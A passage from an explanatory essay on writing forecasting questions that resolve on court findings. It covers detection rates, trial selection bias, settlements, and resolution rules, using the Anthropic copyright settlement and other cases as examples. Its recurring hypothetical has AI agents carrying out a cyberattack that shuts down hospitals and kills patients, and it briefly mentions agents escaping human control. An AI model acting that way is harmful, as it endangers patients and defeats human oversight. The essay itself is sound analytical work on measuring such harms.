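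Relatives of people who died in a widely reported attack are much more likely to sue than patients who don't know their doctor made a mistake. The malpractice figures are more relevant to harm that AI spreads thinly across many people, such as slightly worse medical advice. Such harm could affect thousands of people, hardly any of whom would have a reason to call a lawyer.

Some victims can't take their claims to court. Companies often require customers to accept an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and usually bars class actions. Arbitrators can find facts, but the public rarely sees their findings. In the hospital case, the patients had never accepted the developer's terms of use, so their families could sue. A hospital that was a customer of the developer might have to arbitrate. A state attorney general, who had signed no such contract, could still bring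 an enforcement action.

Legal immunity can end a case before anyone examines the evidence. The US government allows people to sue it for many kinds of carelessness, but not for the military's wartime combat activities or for injuries suffered abroad. Its contractors have a separate defence if they built equipment to government-approved specifications. If a military AI system mistook a clinic for a weapons store, the victims' families might find no American court willing to hear their case, even if many people had died.

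A company may also run out of money. Filing for bankruptcy in the United States automatically stops most lawsuits against it, and victims submit claims to the bankruptcy court or to a fund. PG&E filed less than three months after the Paradise fire and later paid victims through a trust. Criminal cases can continue during a bankruptcy, and the one against PG&E officially confirmed the deaths. A small company that had customised someone else's model might have so little money that no lawyer would take the families' case for a share of the winnings.

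Even a solvent company with no immunity may never face a finding, because families can't prove which patients would have survived or because they settle. In the year to September 2025, federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,681 (0.4%) reached a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit*. Trials were rarer still in the category that contains most large groups of injury claims, which covers personal injury suits between citizens of different states, excluding those over vehicles, shipping and health care. Of the 162,125 such suits closed that year, 115 (0.07%) reached a trial. In 1990, 4.3% of all closed federal civil cases had reached a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

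Most complaints to European regulators also lead to no formal penalty. According to official data cited by PPC Land, 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines.

A disaster could have a much higher chance of reaching trial than the 0.4% rate for a single case, because many people could sue. If 60 families sued separately and each case had an independent 0.4% chance of a trial, the chance of at least one trial would be about 21%. The actual chance could be lower, since the cases wouldn't be independent and one deal could settle all of them. It could also be higher, since a notorious attack could attract plaintiffs and prosecutors who cared more about a public verdict than the average litigant does.

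### Why tried cases are unrepresentative

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) makes the best-known argument against forecasters using harms that reach a verdict to learn about those that don't. It places disputes along a line according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from what the law requires, with plaintiffs starting to win at a certain point. Both sides know where that point is, but each can only estimate, with some error, where their own case lies.

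The two sides go to trial if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

Both estimates are of the plaintiff's probability of winning. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the amount at stake. In the earlier example of a family suing for $10 million, with combined trial costs of $3 million, the gap between the estimates would have to be more than 30 percentage points if settling cost nothing.

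Such a gap is likely only in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which the two sides' estimates of the case's strength differ by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical error. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the legal dividing line, the plaintiff expects a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16%. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial in the family's case. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the line, the two sides put the chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, so they nearly agree. Baseless accusations therefore tend to disappear before trial, as the clearest cases do.

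Priest and Klein also predicted that as both sides got better at judging their cases, plaintiffs would win close to half of all trials, whatever the law required, provided both sides had the same amount at stake. Later researchers have criticised this part of their work most. Klerman and Lee explain that the prediction works only when almost every case settles. Priest and Klein thought this was close to reality because only about 1% of cases went to trial, but judges end many of the others by ruling on motions. Better estimates put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20% or lower. Most studies have found that plaintiffs do not win 50% of trials.

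In newer models of settlement, one side knows more than the other, as an AI developer would if it had the only complete logs. A developer that knows its agents caused the deaths is more willing to accept the families' settlement offer, while one whose logs show they didn't is more likely to refuse and go to trial. Developers that reach a verdict would then be innocent more often than accused developers overall.

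In a study of medical malpractice described by Klerman and Lee, Studdert and Mello asked experts to read the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. If there were 100 claims of each type, 33 would reach trial, and 23 of those would involve no error. Someone who studied only the trials would conclude that about 70% of claims were unfounded, when the true figure would be 50%.

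The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In the thirteenth century, judges began taking jury verdicts even in privately brought criminal cases that the parties had already settled. Klerman compared those verdicts with verdicts in unsettled cases and found that jurors convicted 37% of the defendants who had settled and 82% of those who had not. The bias may sometimes be negligible. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) used confidential reports that New York lawyers had filed about their cases and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment.

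Trial results therefore deserve some weight, but forecasters need to consider what each side knew before the trial. Klerman and Lee (2014) argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that the selection effect in which cases reach trial is only partial, so changes in how often plaintiffs win can still be informative. If AI developers won four of their first five trials, that would not show that four out of five accusations were false, particularly if they had settled 50 other cases.

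### Calculating the detection rate

A forecaster can combine these delays and obstacles into one number, the detection rate:

detection rate = P(suit) × P(finding, given a suit) × average over harm dates of P(lag shorter than the time left)

The last factor is an average because courts have much more time to reach a finding on a disaster in the first month of a question than on one in the last month.

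Suppose a question is open for four years and requires a court's finding of critical harm. Assume that the harm, if it happens, is equally likely at any time in those four years. The probability that somebody sues is 0.9, since dozens of deaths would be hard to ignore. The probability that a suit leads to a qualifying finding is 0.15. This is far above the 0.4% trial rate because many people could sue over one disaster, but it is still low because most would settle and a verdict about one victim would not be enough. A finding takes at least two years, plus a further delay that follows an exponential distribution with an average of three years. This means that after the first two years, a pending finding has the same chance of arriving in the next month however long it has already taken. Half of all findings would then take more than about four years, roughly matching the contested cases in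 the table.

If the disaster happens in the second half of the window, less than two years remain and no finding can arrive in time. If it happens on the first day, the chance that the finding comes before the deadline is 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49%. For disasters spread over the first two years, the average chance is 27%. Half of all disasters fall in those years, so the overall average is about 0.135:

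(1/4) × ∫₀² (1 − e^(−x/3)) dx ≈ 0.135

Here x is the time left after the two-year minimum. The detection rate is 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.135, or about 1.8%, so courts would confirm about 18 of every 1,000 such disasters by the deadline.

To find out what silence from the courts means, write p for the probability of harm before the question opened and d for the detection rate. If courts never confirm a disaster that did not happen, then:

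P(harm, given no finding) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability of a disaster is 10% at the start, it is still about 9.8% after four years without a court finding. In 1,000 questions like this one, 100 disasters occur and courts confirm about two. The other 998 questions all resolve no, even though a disaster occurred in about 98 of them. A forecaster therefore learns almost nothing from the lack of a verdict about whether a disaster occurred.

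A longer window helps less than one might expect. The next table uses the same 10% prior and other assumptions, but the prior now covers the whole window.

| Length of window | Average chance that a finding arrives in time | Detection rate | Probability of harm if there is no finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.135 | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| 8 years | 0.426 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 0.669 | 9.0% | 9.2% |
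| No deadline for the finding | 1 | 13.5% | 8.8% |

After 15 years, delay matters less than the low chance that a disaster ever leads to a finding. Even with unlimited time, the detection rate could not exceed 0.9 × 0.15, or 13.5%. If the probability of a finding given a suit were 0.5 instead of 0.15, the detection rate over 15 years would rise to about 30%, and the absence of a finding would lower the probability of harm to 7.2%.

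Requiring a final judgment lowers the detection rate. If appeals add one year to every lag, the rate in the four-year window falls from 1.8% to about 0.5%. If every losing developer also appeals and wins as often as the defendants that Eisenberg and Heise studied, it falls to 0.3%.

The absence of a lawsuit is much better evidence than the absence of a finding. If victims who sue always do so within six months of the disaster, and nobody sues over a disaster that never happened, the chance that a disaster leads to a suit before the four-year deadline is at least 0.9 × 0.875, or about 79%. Hearing of no suit would then lower the probability of harm from 10% to 2.3% or less. Plaintiffs do bring unfounded suits, but a forecaster can read the complaints to assess them.

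These inputs are all guesses, and the three factors may not be independent. A disaster with thousands of victims would almost certainly lead to a suit, but it would also give the developer more reason to settle and the court more evidence to work through. Forecasters can use their own numbers, but under the assumed lag, even a 10% detection rate in four years would require about a 74% chance that a harm leads to a suit and then to a finding, more than five times the figure used here.

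### Scaling up early counts

Insurers face a similar problem when they sell cover for accidents that take years to turn into claims. At the end of the first year they know about only a few of the claims they will eventually pay, so they multiply the early count by a loss-development factor, which they calculate from how claim counts from earlier years grew.

Suppose an insurer has tracked successful claims over an old type of industrial machine, and no claim takes more than four years (an invented figure).

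| Year of accident | Claims by end of year 1 | By end of year 2 | By end of year 3 | By end of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 2023 | 4 | 20 | 40 | |
| 2024 | 3 | 15 | | |
| 2025 | 5 | | | |

In the three years with enough data, 9 claims at the end of year 1 became 45 by the end of year 2, a factor of 5. The factor is 2 (60/30) for the next step and 1.2 (24/20) for the last. The insurer multiplies the three factors to get 12, so it estimates that the 5 early claims from 2025 will grow to 60. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method.

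A forecaster could treat court findings about AI in the same way if there were enough of them. Under the assumed lag, about 28% of the findings that a disaster will ever produce arrive within three years, so the forecaster would multiply the count at three years by about 3.5. The forecaster would then divide by 0.135, the chance that a harm ever leads to a finding, to estimate the number of harms.

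But the method depends entirely on completed rows, and nobody has one for AI disasters. A forecaster could borrow factors from another field, but that choice would largely determine the estimate. If claims over AI developed like those over the machines, with a total factor of 12, five early findings would imply 60 in the end. If they developed like a faster type of claim, with a total factor of 1.5, the same five would imply seven or eight. Small early counts make the estimate even less reliable, because with a factor of 12, one extra finding in the first year adds 12 to it.

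Past data can also stop being relevant when the law changes. If courts settled whether software is a product, waiting suits might move forward together, and anyone applying the old factors would mistake the sudden increase for a rise in accidents. Asbestos claims surprised insurers in a related way, because the diseases could take decades to appear and the early claims gave little idea of how many would follow.

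The chain-ladder method fails when the early count is zero, since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. For new products, actuaries often use a method that Bornhuetter and Ferguson published in 1972. They start with the number of claims they expected before selling any cover, and replace only the part that should have arrived by now with the actual count. If they expected 12 claims and think a tenth of them should have arrived in the first year, a count of zero lowers the estimate to 10.8. This avoids treating an early lack of claims as proof of safety, but for AI disasters, both the expected total and the share that should have arrived by now would be the forecaster's own assumptions.

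## How to word a question that relies on a legal outcome

In June 2023 Metaculus opened *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023). A yes answer required a fine or payment order of at least $100 million before 2026, "because of how they used data to train a large AI model". Forecasters at one point put the chance at 10%. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, but the headline wording still left room to argue about whether the answer was yes.

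### Anthropic's settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following summer, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to the news agency AP (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* explains that he then let the authors represent other copyright owners, but only in claims about piracy. Damages could have reached $150,000 per work, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the theoretical total above $70 billion. Anthropic settled in late August for about $3,000 per book, before a trial due in December.

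It is debatable whether a court ordered this payment. Anthropic agreed to it in a contract, but a judge had to approve the terms because a class settlement binds thousands of people who never negotiated it. That approval is a court order. The full title of the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) even includes the word "judgment".

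Two other platforms had questions about the same case, with opposite rules on settlements. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) required only that the parties announce a settlement of all the piracy claims, and court approval was "immaterial". It closed yes on 26 August, although its 11 forecasters had put the chance at 25%. Manifold's *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages* required a court order, so a settlement without one meant no. When a trader asked whether a settlement of over $1B would resolve no, the market's creator confirmed that it would, provided the case settled "without a >= $1B court order". That condition brings back the original doubt, because a judge later signed an order approving a $1.5 billion payment.

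People could also disagree about whether Anthropic paid because of how it used data in training. On a strict reading, it paid for how it got the books, since Alsup had held that training itself was lawful. But Terms.Law's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion "Speeding Ticket"* (2025) says the authors also gave up their claims over past training. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025), the authors' lawyer, Justin Nelson, called the deal both a precedent "requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners" and a message that taking books from pirate websites is wrong. The phrase "because of how they obtained or used data" would have covered both readings.

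The date is harder to determine. The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* reports that Alsup at first refused to approve the deal. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have since appealed. Only the announcement and the preliminary approval came before 2026. Final approval fits the phrase "order to pay" better, because the judge could have rejected the deal until then. On that reading the answer is no, even though the amount Anthropic had agreed to pay was public in September 2025.

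On 30 October 2025, five weeks after the preliminary approval, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) was 15.5%. The settlement was already public, so unless the forecasters expected another large payment within two months, they were mostly predicting how Metaculus would interpret its own wording.

The deadline was also too early for an ordinary trial. The median federal civil case that goes to trial takes almost three years to get there, and the question was open for about two and a half, so even a suit filed on the day the question opened would normally have reached trial too late.

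### Settlements, wins and losses

A question can avoid the argument over whether a settlement is an order by listing settlement as a separate answer. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025), about the film studios' case against the image-generation company Midjourney, does this. Its five forecasters gave settlement 33.2%, a win for the studios of at least $50 million 20.1%, and "other ruling" 23.3%. The question runs from July 2025 to the end of 2028, which leaves time for a trial if the case reaches one in the federal median time, but probably not for an appeal. In Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit*, a similar question about OpenAI and Microsoft, forecasters gave settlement 51.4%.

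This works well for a question about how one named lawsuit will end. It's less useful for a question about harm, because a forecaster who learns that the hospital families settled still doesn't know what killed the patients.

Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, has standard terms called *CASEWIN* for contracts on who wins a case. A party that receives a disclosed settlement payment counts as the winner. If the settlement terms are sealed and no listed source reports within seven days who paid, neither side wins. A ruling on liability alone doesn't count until the court decides the damages, and appeals don't count. These rules let an exchange pay its traders promptly, but they would be a bad way to judge harm. A developer would count as losing if it paid one patient's family $50,000 to avoid a trial, but not if it secretly paid $50 million.

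A loss for the plaintiff can be just as uninformative. Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* lists a market with almost the same rules for Musk's suit over OpenAI's shift towards making money. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The market's rules make this a no, but the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged Musk. If the hospital families missed their filing deadline, a question about liability for the 60 deaths would resolve no in the same way.

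### Questions about AI injuries and SB 53

Manifold's *Will an AI provider be sued due to the actions taken* comes closer to AI disasters, with the example of GPT-4 injuring someone with a robot arm. The headline requires only that someone sues by the end of 2025. Under the rules, the case must also "come to either a settlement, trial, or other resolution", but it need not do so by the deadline if somebody has determined that it has "some merit". Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, which fits the headline. Their case had not reached a trial or a settlement by the end of that year, and the rules don't specify who decides whether a case has merit.

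Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) was about whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53. A yes would have shown that the law was vulnerable, not that a developer had broken it or hurt anyone. A question about whether the attorney general will win a penalty would be more relevant, but most violations of SB 53 can occur without anyone being hurt, so the question would have to cover only a failure to report an incident in which somebody was hurt.

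A question can also name the wrong defendant. Accrue's market *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* resolves yes only if prosecutors charge the AI itself, and charging the company behind it is not enough. American prosecutors charge people and organisations, so this market would almost certainly resolve no even if an AI system had killed thousands.

### Dating the harm by the ruling

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and labels them as incidents or hazards. It recorded the K.G.M. verdict of March 2026 as an incident in several entries. *Google and Meta Found Liable for AI-Driven Social Media Addiction* and *US Jury Finds Meta and YouTube Liable for AI-Driven Social Media Harm* both describe the verdict. *US Jury Holds Meta and Google Liable for AI-Driven Addictive Design*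 combines it with the New Mexico verdict against Meta, and *Meta and Google Appeal $6 Million Ruling Over AI-Driven Social Media Addiction* covers the companies' appeals.

K.G.M. started using YouTube when she was six, more than a decade before the trial. Anyone who used these entries to measure the harm AI did in 2026 would count an injury that began many years earlier, and would count it four times. A graph of the entries could show a sharp rise in harm when only the number of court rulings had risen.

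The entries also overstate what the jury decided. The entry on the appeals calls the role of AI "explicit in the legal findings", although the jurors did not have to choose which feature of Instagram was to blame. It adds that the appeals make no difference because "the harm has already been established at trial". The OECD labels these explanations as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official views. If a forecasting question relied on the monitor, a person would need to merge duplicate entries and check when each injury happened.

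Traders have also fought over dates. In July 2026, two of them sued Polymarket over a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that Polymarket resolved the market to "no", although Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. A filing that covers sales through 31 May could hardly appear before the month ended, so the market's rules have to specify whether the sale or the proof of it must meet the deadline. A question about an AI disaster likewise has to specify whether the deadline applies to the disaster or the verdict.

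A court order can be granted on one date and take effect on another. In Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs US gov*, a trader argued that answers about an injunction should resolve yes because the judge had granted it, although it would not take effect until the government had time to appeal. Careful rules can prevent some of these disputes. In Good Judgment Open's *In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI, will a federal court* (2025), it did not matter whether the newspaper won an injunction or a restraining order. Anyone writing a question like that should also decide whether a suspended order counts.

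### Ranking the possible triggers

A question could resolve on any step in a lawsuit. The table lists six steps in their usual order, with the delay in one real case for each.

| Trigger | Delay after the harm | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | About 1 month (state attorneys general and OpenAI) | Officials have questions |
| Complaint | 4 months (California's suit against OpenAI) | What the plaintiff alleges |
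| Surviving a motion to dismiss | 15 months (Garcia v. Character.AI) | The law would allow the claim if the allegations were true |
| Settlement | 23 months (Garcia v. Character.AI) | The parties preferred a deal to a trial |
| Verdict | 6 years 3 months (Benavides v. Tesla) | The facts that the jury had to decide |
| Final judgment | More than 11 years (Sony v. Cox) | No party can still appeal |

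Later triggers are generally stronger evidence, but not always by enough to justify the wait. A case takes about a year after filing to survive a motion to dismiss, and its survival adds almost no information about the facts. A settlement can take longer still, and its value as evidence depends on what the company paid and conceded. A verdict adds the most, because by then a judge or jury has weighed the evidence. Waiting for a final judgment guards against relying on a verdict based on bad evidence, but it can also exclude a sound finding because the plaintiff lost on a point of law.

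A question about harm should accept a formal admission, such as a guilty plea or a signed statement of fact, as well as a verdict. PG&E's guilty plea over the Paradise fire confirmed the deaths, and it came sooner after the harm than the settlement in the Garcia case did.

A filed complaint is the best early trigger, mainly because the absence of a suit is good evidence that no disaster occurred. But a complaint alone should never resolve a question about harm as yes. A forecaster who wants an early signal could ask separately whether relatives of more than 50 people will file wrongful-death suits over one AI incident.

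### Remedies and their costs

The most useful change is to give the harm and the finding separate deadlines. For example, the harm might have to begin by the end of 2030, while a court could confirm it years later. Without this, an old injury can count as a new one, as K.G.M.'s did in the OECD's monitor. Separate deadlines work badly for gradual harms, since nobody can name the day an app made a teenager depressed, and the jury in K.G.M.'s case did not have to. A question writer who wants to include such harms has to choose another date, such as the plaintiff's first diagnosis, though it will sometimes be arbitrary.

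The deadline for the finding should then be late. Under the assumptions used earlier for a four-year question, courts would confirm only about 1.8% of disasters in time. Suppose that the disaster must still happen within those four years, but courts get another six to reach a finding. The time left after the two-year minimum then ranges from four to eight years, so the average chance that a finding arrives in time is

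(1/4) × ∫₄⁸ (1 − e^(−x/3)) dx ≈ 0.85

and the detection rate rises to 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 11.5%.

Forecasters may have to wait ten years for their scores, and many will lose interest. In Manifold's *Will a US entity force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models*, a trader was reluctant to bet on "such an indefinite timeline" and noted that this reluctance could distort the displayed probability. A question without any outer limit is worse, because forecasters can't plan for a fixed date. Manifold's *Will the New York Times v. OpenAI suit cause a setback* can stay open until six months after appeals are no longer possible, and nobody knows when that will be.

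The question needs a rule for settlements, because developers will settle most cases they expect to lose. It's better to count a settlement as a yes only if it includes a signed statement of the relevant facts, regardless of the payment. That includes guilty pleas and other deals in which the company admits what happened, but excludes payments made to avoid a trial over a false accusation. The rule will still miss many real disasters, because companies can pay more to keep such statements out. Voiding the question whenever a case settles would not solve this problem, because it would remove many of the clearest disasters from the forecasters' record.

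The simplest rule for reversals is to count the first decision regardless of what happens on appeal. Manifold's market on Anthropic did this by accepting an order "even if later modified, reduced, or overturned". A more precise rule for a question about harm is to disregard a finding only if a higher court rejects it for lack of evidence or orders a new trial on that fact. If the appeal judges hold that the developer owed the patients no legal duty, the finding about the deaths still counts. Somebody has to read the opinion to apply this rule, and it may be unclear. For example, an appeals court might order a new trial because of a faulty jury instruction without explaining which of the jury's answers the instruction affected.

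Even with all these rules, courts would miss most disasters. A panel of experts with no deadline could decide the cases that courts leave open, using investigators' reports, medical studies and any documents produced in discovery.

The main objection is that a panel brings back the subjective judgment that a legal trigger was meant to avoid. It can't subpoena a developer's logs, and its members may have interests of their own. On Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputed resolutions, and some of them have bet on the markets they judge. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that one prominent voter admitted doing this regularly. He argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". AI safety experts who don't bet on the question would be a third possibility, though many work for developers or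 have made public predictions about disasters.

A panel's mistakes can matter even if they are rare. Suppose it identifies half of the disasters that courts miss, and wrongly confirms a disaster in 2% of the cases where none occurred. In 1,000 questions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, courts and the panel together would confirm about 56 of the 100 real disasters, compared with about 12 for courts alone. They would also confirm 18 that never happened, so almost a quarter of the yes answers would be wrong. The panel therefore needs a higher standard than "more likely than not", even though this will make it miss more real disasters.

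### Rewriting a question about the hospital attack

Suppose somebody had written this question before AI agents shut down the hospitals: "Will a court find an AI company liable for a hospital cyberattack that kills dozens of people before 2031?" Even after the attack, it could resolve no because a jury thought the developer had been careful, every family settled, or the verdict arrived in 2032. Readers could also disagree about whether "before 2031" applies to the deaths or to the finding.

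The table replaces each part of the question and adds the rules it lacks.

| Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| "Will a court find" | Has a judge or jury found, or has a defendant admitted in a guilty plea or a signed statement of facts filed in court, that both facts below are true? Separate findings about the same attack can be combined. |
| "an AI company liable for" | Fact 1: AI agents carried out most of the steps that shut down the hospitals' systems. It does not matter who the defendant is, whether anyone is liable, or whether a person directed the agents. |
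| "a hospital cyberattack" | Shutdowns count as one attack if the same person or the same group of agents caused them and they began within 30 days of each other. |
| "that kills dozens of people" | Fact 2: More than 50 people died within 90 days of the first shutdown who would probably have survived without the attack. A statistical estimate counts if the judge or jury accepted it. |
| "before 2031" | The first shutdown must happen between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. The finding or admission must come by 31 December 2036. |
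| No rule on settlements | A payment, a promise or a consent judgment does not count without an admission of the facts. |
| No rule on reversals | A finding stands unless, by 31 December 2036, a higher court has rejected it for lack of evidence or ordered a new trial on that fact. |
| No fallback | If credible reports describe such an attack but no finding or admission qualifies, five experts named in advance, none with a stake in the question, decide by 30 June 2037 and publish their reasons. Yes requires four of them to think both facts at least 90% likely. No requires four to think this at most 10% likely. Otherwise the question is void. If there are no such reports, it resolves no. |

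The new wording no longer requires liability, because a careful developer's agents can kill people too. It also covers an attack that a criminal directed, so a forecaster interested only in agents that escape human control would need a separate question.

The rule on statistical estimates matters most when no family can prove its own case, as in the earlier example of 150 deaths. If the state brought a public nuisance case and the judge accepted an expert's estimate that the attack had caused about 60 of those deaths, that would establish the second fact.

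Suppose the attack happens in January 2027. If the developer pleads guilty in 2029 and admits both facts, the question resolves yes. It also resolves yes if a judge finds both facts in 2030, even if an appeals court rules in 2032 that the developer owed the patients no duty. If one family wins a verdict and the developer settles with the other 59 without admitting anything, the courts will have confirmed one death, and the panel will have to decide about the rest.
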